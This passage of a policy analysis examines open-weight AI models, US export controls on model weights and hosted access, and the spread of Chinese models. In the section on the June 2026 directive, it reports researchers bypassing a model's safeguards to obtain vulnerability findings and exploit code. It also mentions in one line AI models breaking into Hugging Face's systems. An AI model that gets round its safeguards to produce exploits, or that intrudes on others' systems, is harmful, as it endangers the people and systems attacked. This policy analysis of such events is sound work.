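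### Meta's reply and its offer to American defense agencies

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized" and broke its acceptable-use policy. According to Tom's Hardware, it also dismissed the model involved as outdated. Cheung calls Meta's terms "paper tigers", and Pomfret and Pang point out that the company had few means of enforcing them once the models were public.

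Within days, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that United States government agencies could use Llama for defense and national security. He named 14 companies that would help, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Microsoft. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents for technicians, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it to plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that Scale AI's version, built on Llama 3, became Defense Llama. Clegg's post is also weak evidence of operational use, because it named no military unit that already relied on the model. In September 2025, Meta extended the offer to allied countries in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*.

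The American agencies gained permission to use Llama, contractors to adapt it, and secure cloud services to run it. Chinese researchers could download the same weights, so the agencies had no exclusive hold on them. A coalition that published its models would also be unable to keep the weights to its members. It could still reserve technical help and hosting for them, which might give a small state a real reason to join. A state with its own engineers and servers would lose much less by staying out.

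Clegg argued that a global open standard for AI would emerge whether or not the United States took part, and that it should be American. Fortune (2024) read his post mainly as an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one. Meta had an obvious commercial interest in the argument, but that does not make it wrong. The argument is, however, in tension with denying AI models to non-party states, because an American model can become a world standard only if people in many countries can get it, including countries that an AI treaty might exclude.

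### Meta's turn away from open weights, and its partial return

Llama lost its lead among open models in 2025, as Chinese models improved and Llama 4 disappointed developers. *Life After Llama* reports that critics accused Meta of letting benchmark answers into Llama 4's training data, which would have inflated its scores. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and made Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI, its chief AI officer.

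The reorganized laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but did not release its weights. Users could access the model through Meta's app and website, and only selected partners got a preview of its API. Fortune (2026) judged this arrangement more restrictive than that of rivals' paid models. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

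The first came four months later, on 10 August, when Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard license that sets few conditions. Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model* explains that Meta made it largely by distillation from Muse Spark and compressed it to under 20 gigabytes so that it would run on a home computer with one consumer graphics card. A company can therefore keep its large model closed and still publish part of that model's ability in a smaller one. A treaty clause that covered only the large model's weights would not cover the smaller model.

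On 15 October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta announced it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the model, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), so even a model of this size no longer needs a data centre. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because others can modify open weights.

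Meta did not return to its old policy. It kept Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, closed, and Wang said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. He also expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that he regarded foreign adoption as a good outcome. In November Meta launched a small, cheap model, Muse Ember, as a paid service, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026). Meta now seems to decide model by model, keeping its best models closed and publishing slightly less advanced ones. This resembles a release limit with a moving threshold, except that Meta sets the threshold and can change it at any time.

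### What one firm's withdrawal takes away

When a CFC plant closes, world supply falls by the amount the plant made, at least until other plants expand. Open-weight models work differently because a user needs only the best one available. Suppose three developers publish models that score 50, 48 and 45 on an ability test, and a non-party downloads the first. If the first developer had not released its model, the non-party would have used the second and lost two points. If only the third developer had withheld its model, the non-party would have lost nothing.

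Meta no longer had the strongest open model when it kept Muse Spark's weights closed, so its retreat probably did little harm to anyone who wanted the best one available. The older Llama files also stayed in circulation. Developers who had built products on Llama had reason to worry because they couldn't expect a better version, but they could switch to another model family. By August, The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) was describing a wave of Chinese open-weight models that were closing the gap with the leading American models at much lower prices.

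Withdrawal would matter more if the leading developer were far ahead, or if several developers withdrew together. With scores of 50, 30 and 28, the leader's withdrawal would lower the best score available to a non-party by 20 points. With the original scores, the top two developers would both have to withdraw to lower it by even five. A coalition could arrange a joint withdrawal, which a single firm cannot, but it would have to include every developer close to the front.

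Meta's retreat is only a rough guide to how such restraint would work. The company kept Muse Spark closed for its own business reasons, not to keep it from any country, and the period without a new open Muse model lasted only four months. Still, competition seems to have helped bring Meta back to open releases. When Zuckerberg released Muse Glimmer, he complained that foreign laboratories had an advantage because American ones faced more restrictions on training data. He also argued that restricting access to foreign open models was not an effective answer.

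## United States controls on closed models, 2025 and 2026

The United States government twice tried to keep closed models from foreigners. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to get a license before giving any foreigner access to two of them. Neither measure applied to open-weight models, so both test how much restricting closed models can achieve while others remain free to download.

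### The weights control in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule tightened controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight" models, according to its abstract in the Federal Register. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the aim as controlling the spread of advanced AI for national security while promoting its economic and social benefits.

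Export regulations sort controlled items into numbered categories called Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs). The rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that China's draft export rules also use. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Training a model of that size would reach the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens.

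The category did not cover published weights, even for models above the threshold. BIS said this was because the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a license "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left room for BIS to change its position, but a later rule could restrict only models not yet published.

BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the strongest open-weight model. It argued that anyone planning to threaten American security would have "no incentive to divert" a weaker closed model. Suppose two closed models above the compute threshold score 70 and 60 on a test of ability, and the best open model scores 55. Both closed models need a license. If a developer then releases an open model that scores 65, the weaker closed model no longer needs one, and an open model that scored 75 would exempt both. BIS's reasoning applies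 wherever the open model comes from, so a Chinese company could in effect end an American control on a closed model by releasing a better open model.

This was a sensible way to avoid pointless restrictions, and treaty drafters could copy it. But it means that which models can be withheld depends on the most capable developer willing to publish its model weights, and that developer may be outside the coalition.

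A further exemption covered models derived from published weights, provided that the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. Fine-tuning rarely comes near either limit.

The rule also did not restrict hosted access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it controlled model weights rather than models as such. Customers abroad could therefore keep using closed American models, and the control mainly affected companies that wanted to send weights abroad, for example to run a model in a foreign data centre.

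### What American law counts as published

BIS based its definition of published weights on an older provision of the Export Administration Regulations, 15 CFR 734.7. Under this provision, technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Most published items fall outside the regulations, regardless of how dangerous they are or the nationality of the people who download them.

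A developer that posts weights on a public website and lets anyone redistribute them meets the definition. Meta's first LLaMA release would not have met it, because the weights went only to approved applicants.

BIS could have controlled published weights, as it had continued to control encryption software after publication. Leaving open weights uncontrolled under the Diffusion Rule was therefore a policy choice, which BIS could reverse by regulation within whatever limits the First Amendment sets.

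### What the rescission of May 2025 did

The rule took effect the day BIS issued it, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). On 13 May, under President Trump, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and said that a formal notice in the Federal Register and a replacement rule would follow.

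The announcement's immediate effect was to assure exporters that BIS would not act against them, but it did not by itself repeal the published regulation. Some lawyers describe the rule as rescinded from that day. Mayer Brown, writing in June 2026, still called its status a "non-enforcement policy", which describes the announcement's effect more exactly. Officials can probably reverse such a policy more easily than they could write a new rule. BIS never enforced the weights control, so there is no record of how exporters or foreign buyers would have behaved under it.

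### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive computer security work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, requiring the company to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply, and that no government had previously used American export controls to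 cut off foreign access to a frontier model. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license from that moment on and, unlike a new rule, requires no public consultation.

The order also applied inside the United States. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, which included some of Anthropic's staff.

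Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider can use an internet address to estimate which country a user is in, but not the user's nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The company later changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, and HSF Kramer presumes it did so to comply with the directive.

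The shutdown showed that a government can cut off hosted access worldwide within hours, which it cannot do for published weights. It also showed that the cutoff can be crude if the provider has not prepared for it. A treaty that named non-party states would be easier to apply than a ban on all foreigners, since a provider could block traffic from those countries and check its business customers. The provider would still have to find out who was behind accounts registered elsewhere.

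### Why the government acted, and what the order withheld

Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

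The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's position through David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

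Anthropic then tested other models on the tasks from the Amazon report. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. If that is right, foreigners could still get this exploit code elsewhere.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result. The tests also covered only what one bypass had exposed. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. A broader bypass of Fable 5 might therefore have given foreign users abilities that no open model had, although Anthropic said that nobody had found one. The case for the order thus depended on what a later bypass might expose, and the tests do not show how likely such a bypass was.

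The government left little public evidence on this point. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. A month earlier, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) had asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies and, if not, what authority it had to bypass that process.

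### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved partners and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners the same day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and HSF Kramer report that the administration had asked for this limit without issuing an export order.

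Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, after what Cyber Security News (2026) called an 18-day standoff, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the scope of the requirement again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

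In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company promised government evaluators computing power for their research and earlier access to new models.

This kind of settlement works only for a closed model, because a new filter on Anthropic's servers would not affect copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

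The administration continued to treat open and closed models differently. In August 2026 it drew up a voluntary framework for testing the cyber capabilities of new models before release, and insiders told Tech Brew that it covers only closed models. The White House did not explain why. Tech Brew suggests that reviewing an open model's safeguards achieves little because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* replies that fine-tuning can strip safeguards from closed models too.

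Another reason to include open models in pre-release review is that a government can keep their weights from spreading only before release. Evaluators could test what a model can do with its safeguards removed and advise against publication if the results were bad. A voluntary American scheme could do this only for developers that chose to take part.

### Whether hosted access is an export

A treaty ban enforced through export law would cover hosted models only if remote use counts as an export. That was unclear under American law before June 2026, and Lutnick's letter did not settle it.

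Rozenshtein argues that weights are the easiest part of a model to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers when customers used the models, so a control on the weights alone would have applied to foreign employees who handled them, not to ordinary users.

The government might instead treat a model's answers as controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a cyber weapon could qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not specify any kind of answer or a controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

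Companies had long relied on three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have the power to control remote access. The inference is fair but not conclusive, since legislators also pass bills to confirm powers that are in doubt.

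The Harvard Law Review essay adds that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. Fable 5's users saw its answers but never its weights or source code. The government would likely reply that access makes distillation possible. The essay compares this to object code, from which engineers can sometimes recover source code. The regulations still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

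This comparison is persuasive for someone who asks a few hundred questions. It is less persuasive for a laboratory that uses thousands of accounts to collect training data, though a limit on bulk querying would deal with that problem without banning every foreign user. The comparison also applies only to foreigners in the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export.

The authorities Lutnick cited were also an awkward fit. One was a provision on military intelligence users in a defined group of countries, but he used it to require licenses worldwide. The other lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for fearing foreign military use, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. *Two Export-Control Readings of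 the Fable 5 Suspension*, by Loveless, supports the government's side, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the publication exclusion by arguing that the software was already widely disseminated. That defence looks weak because, although millions of people could use Fable 5, none received a copy they could pass on.

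Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, before a court had decided whether access was an export. Treaty drafters could avoid this dispute by naming hosted access in the text, and each party would then have to make sure its own law covered it.

### Reactions abroad and open weights as insurance

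The clearest harm was to US allies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss set back allies' cyber capabilities. Legion alleged that its business suffered when its Canadian teams lost access to the model.

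The order's effect on what other countries did is harder to determine. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists three releases that followed the order. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese laboratory Sakana marketed its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

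Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was coincidence. The marketing supports them, especially Sakana's, which explicitly mentions export controls. But large models take time to train, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before Lutnick wrote his letter. The order may have affected the release date and the slogan, but it cannot be the reason Z.ai built the model. Much of the wider move to Chinese open models that Graylin and Rosenwasser describe had also begun well before June 2026.

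They also exaggerate the effect on American laboratories. They say a ban on foreign nationals shuts out most of the laboratories' engineers, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading ones were born abroad. But the order did not apply to the many people born abroad who have become citizens or permanent residents.

Their main practical point does not depend on these claims. Users of hosted American models now know that the US government can cut off their access overnight, and a downloaded open-weight model protects against that. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that even Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate".

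The protection works like insurance, because a user can keep an open model in reserve while still using the better closed one. As an invented example, suppose a ministry sees a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its closed model, and that the loss would cost it 50 units with no substitute ready but only 10 with a tested open model on its own servers. The reserve then saves it 4 units a year on average, and is worth having if it costs less than that. The reserve also matters for a treaty, because it reduces the value of threatening a cut-off from 50 units to 10 for whoever could make the threat.

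Most states have few other ways to protect themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the cost of training leading models has grown by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. They recommend combining open-weight models with negotiated guarantees of access, regional cooperation and domestic capacity to run models. Just Security likewise expects most governments and universities to build on open models, because they will never be able to train frontier models from scratch. The 18-day cut-off was too short to test this forecast.

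Open-weight models offer only limited insurance against losing access to closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski find this hedge "more capable and more politically exposed" than people commonly assume. A state can keep a downloaded model indefinitely, but it gets a better one only if a developer, often a foreign one, keeps publishing. Developers can stop at any time, as Meta's retreat in April 2026 showed. If a reserve model is not replaced, it falls further behind the closed ones each year, and a cut-off then does more harm.

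The directive was also harsher than a treaty ban would be. A state threatened with trade restrictions under the Montreal Protocol could avoid them by joining or by meeting the treaty's standards. Canada had no such choice in June 2026, because Lutnick's order applied to allies and rivals alike and set no condition that a foreign government could meet. The only possible response was to find a substitute. If a coalition gave outsiders clear terms for admission and fair warning, some might join instead, though a state that could fall back on a good open model would have less reason to.

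## DeepSeek and Qwen: how far open weights spread

A state that lost access to closed American models in 2026 would probably have switched to a Chinese open-weight model. The two dominant families come from DeepSeek, which publishes a few very large models, and Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company that publishes hundreds of versions of Qwen, most of them small. Because both companies are Chinese, limits on release set by a coalition of the United States and its allies would not bind them.

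### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a week after the Commerce Department put closed weights under export control. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek claimed it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. The company released the model under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the release surprised people abroad, and probably many officials in Beijing too, who had thought China was further behind.

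R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte AI chips can hold. The model uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which saves computation, but all of them have to be in memory. For people with less hardware, DeepSeek also published smaller models, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that by May 2026 the one based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had 24.7 million downloads and R1 itself had 24.8 million. DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor of Meta, built another from the published weights of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

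R1 also shows how a compute threshold can miss an important model. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of its training compute, counting only the 37 billion parameters in use at any time, is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in the American rule. That rule exempted published weights anyway, but a treaty with the same threshold and no exemption would still have allowed DeepSeek's release.

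### Qwen's many sizes

Alibaba's strategy is to offer a model for almost any hardware. The Qwen3 family, which it began publishing in April 2025, has 66 models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, runs on a phone or an old laptop, and the largest, with 235 billion, needs a server. By August 2026 Alibaba had published more than 460 Qwen models. Alibaba released all of its July 2025 Qwen models under the permissive Apache 2.0 license (Willison, 2025).

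A developer can test an idea on a small Qwen model and later move to a larger one without learning new tools. The Straits Times' *Alibaba’s AI models reach 3 billion downloads, outpacing Meta and Google* describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which more developers make more derivative models, and these attract more users.

Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivative models on Hugging Face rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942 million, about twice as many as Llama.

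DeepSeek leads only among the largest models, with 47 per cent of downloads of models over 250 billion parameters. Qwen has 44 per cent of downloads of models under 10 billion.

### Two ways of counting downloads

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT and grouped them by the region where each developer is headquartered. In March 2025, American models had 177 million cumulative downloads on Hugging Face and Chinese models had 97 million. Chinese models took the lead that summer, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

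Qwen accounts for about 82 per cent of Chinese model downloads. Without it, China would have about 208 million downloads, well behind the United States, so China's lead depends largely on what one company decides to publish.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider field that included image, speech and video models. They used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. To limit the effect of automated downloads, they counted at most one download per user per day and, for their main rankings, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese developers received 17.1 per cent of downloads and those from American developers 15.8 per cent.

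Others report a much larger Chinese share. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41 per cent for the past year. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Longpre and colleagues assigned 57.6 per cent of downloads to individual users and international online groups instead of countries. Among the downloads they did assign to a country, China had about 40 per cent and the United States 37 per cent, so on that reading China had a narrow lead in mid-2025.

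The two studies also rank the Chinese companies differently. Longpre and colleagues found that DeepSeek had 9.6 per cent of recent downloads and Qwen 4.6 per cent, and that R1 was the most downloaded new model. Lambert and Brand put Qwen far ahead. The studies cover different models and periods, but one would expect this reversal if software repeatedly fetches small Qwen models and a daily limit removes most of the repeats.

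In its report of 14 August 2026, Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads so far that year, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. Constellation Research, quoting the same report, puts the number of Qwen derivatives at 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, while Alibaba claims more than 300,000. The gap may come from different definitions of a derivative. In March, Hugging Face found about 113,000 by one definition and more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name.

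### Automatic downloads, mirrors and private copies

Hugging Face counts a download whenever someone's software requests a model's files, whether or not anyone uses the model. Many companies test their programs automatically after each change, and each test may download a model again. For example, Longpre and colleagues report that tests of vLLM, a program for running models, kept downloading an old, small Meta model that hardly anyone used. If a company runs such a test 50 times a day, it adds 18,250 downloads a year to a raw count and 365 to a count limited to one a day.

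Other factors make the download totals too low. As with Llama, one downloaded copy can serve thousands of people. Users also get models from mirrors, other sites that host the same files. The largest in China is ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. Some users download a compressed version from a volunteer group such as lmstudio-community, whose copies made up 16.4 per cent of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' count. The study's national ranking lists such groups as international, even though some of their copies are of Chinese models.

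Download totals that include mirrors are hard to check. Alibaba says Qwen has passed three billion downloads. The Straits Times reported that this took six months, while CCPIT describes it as the cumulative total across all platforms. The cumulative reading is more likely, since *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, in the state-run Global Times, also calls the figure cumulative. The same article cites a Chinese ministry's claim, which no public log supports, that all Chinese open models together had more than 10 billion downloads by July 2026.

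Lambert and Brand acknowledge these faults but argue that the available measures of use all show the same trend. That agreement is a good reason to trust the direction of change, but it does not justify treating a billion downloads as a billion uses or comparing totals across platforms.

For a treaty, the size of the downloaded models matters more than the total number of downloads. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's August findings, states that models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads among models of known size. Those with more than 100 billion account for 1 per cent. No plausible treaty would restrict the small models, so most downloads are irrelevant to keeping models from non-party states. Downloads of the models that matter are a small fraction of the total, but a state needs only one download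 to obtain a model.

Small models are also much weaker. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a comparison by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no reason to exaggerate the gap.

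### Measuring use instead of downloads

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, counts the tokens each model processes. In the week of 19 to 25 October 2026, Chinese models processed 93.5 trillion tokens and American ones 22.5 trillion, out of 188 trillion, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*. Chinese models had led for 26 weeks in a row.

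Tokens are better evidence of use than downloads, but OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, bypassing OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure partly because it favours models that are hard to get elsewhere. Price also affects use, and one of the five most used models that week was free. In mid-2025 closed models still earned 96 per cent of model revenue on OpenRouter, according to Linux Foundation figures cited by Tom's Hardware. Developers seem to use Chinese open models for large volumes of cheap work and pay for closed ones when the task justifies the price.

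### Governments and companies that built on Chinese weights

The clearest cases come from American allies and partners. In March 2026, the Japanese internet company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, with partial funding from a government programme. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* recounts that the model's configuration files showed Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. The same programme helped fund a model that the Japanese company Abeja built on Qwen. Both companies found it cheaper to start from Chinese weights, even though Japan has money, engineers and access to American chips.

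AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, makes Sea-Lion, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Sea-Lion, too, is built on Qwen. Using Qwen does not necessarily commit Singapore to Alibaba. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the region's flagship models have deliberately mixed American and Chinese bases, which protects their makers if either supplier stops publishing.

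Malaysia's experience shows that outside pressure can still affect the hardware and public projects built around open weights. In 2025 its government announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Washington could object because the project was public and involved Chinese hardware. It would have had much less to object to if a ministry had quietly run the same weights on servers it already owned.

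American companies also use Chinese weights. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese one. When American AI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company used a Chinese model to investigate, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). Wallstreetcn, citing Hugging Face's report, says that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models. A coalition that forbade its members to use foreign weights would have to replace models on which its own companies had already built products.

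The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Global Times reports that 49.3 per cent were derived from Chinese models, 35.9 per cent from American ones and 14.9 per cent from South Korean ones. The Chinese share had been 1.2 per cent in 2023. Many of the published models are probably experiments, and the study does not measure how many people use each one.

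In the Korean study, output from Chinese models cost about one thirty-fourth as much as output from top-tier models. The difference shrank to about fourfold on a full set of test tasks, probably because the cheaper models write more text to solve the same problem. That is still a large saving for a service with heavy traffic, and an official at one South Korean start-up said it mainly used Qwen and DeepSeek for such services.

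It is less clear how hard it would be to stop using these models. Sharma compares them to the Huawei equipment that Congress has tried to remove from rural American networks, where approved costs have grown to $4.98 billion and the work is still unfinished. She concedes that dependence on AI models is still shallow, since a ministry can retrain its system on an American model within months. Hugging Face's data support this, because interest in an open model typically lasts only about six weeks after release. Users move quickly to good new models, so a supplier that stopped publishing would soon lose them, provided that someone else still published.

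### What the bans on DeepSeek covered

Soon after R1's release, several governments restricted DeepSeek, mostly because its app and website send users' data to servers in China. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again about two months later. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek's services from government systems. Despite these measures, people in all four places could still download the weights from Hugging Face.

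In July 2025, the Czech cyber security agency warned against using DeepSeek's apps, websites and programming interface, but explicitly exempted the open models if they ran locally without contact with the company's servers. Similarly, Microsoft forbade its employees to use the DeepSeek app while selling customers access to R1 on Microsoft's servers.

In December 2025 Congress went further for the military, ordering the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. That order did cover weights, since a copy on a Pentagon server is a DeepSeek model even if it never connects to China. But it restricted only the government's own use. Sharma points out that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing, and she doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful.

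A local copy sends no data to China, so regulators worried about privacy had little reason to restrict it, and these cases don't show that governments tried to stop the weights and failed. The bans were meant to keep a foreign product out, like the Montreal Protocol's ban on importing CFCs from non-parties, whereas denial is meant to keep a coalition's own product in. The cases do show that officials could find and instruct an app store, a government department or a hosting company, but had no obvious way to instruct everyone who held a copy.

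### Why Chinese companies publish

Money is the simplest explanation for why Alibaba releases Qwen's weights. Sharma describes Qwen as a way to bring customers to Alibaba Cloud, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year in new infrastructure. A company that builds its product on Qwen's free weights may well rent Alibaba's servers to run it, and Alibaba sells its cloud service to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. Alibaba has this motive only while free weights bring in more business than they give away, and late in 2026 it withheld some of its weights.

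Smaller companies have less to sell and need the attention more. Webster argues that DeepSeek's fame showed Chinese start-ups how an open release could attract investors and talented staff. He adds that they have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models. If they publish the weights, other companies can serve those users on their own chips. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged the open releases that weaken other efforts to deny access to AI. Webster does not claim that the chip shortage alone caused these releases, and DeepSeek had published its models before R1 made it famous. Still, a coalition that withheld chips from capable outsiders would give those outsiders the same incentive to publish.

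Publishing weights also helps with trust. A foreign bank that would not send customer records to a server in China can run Qwen on its own machines, where Alibaba never sees them. The bans on DeepSeek's app made this option more valuable, because they blocked the hosted service in some places but left the weights available. However, a local copy still has any political censorship or hidden faults its developer trained into it.

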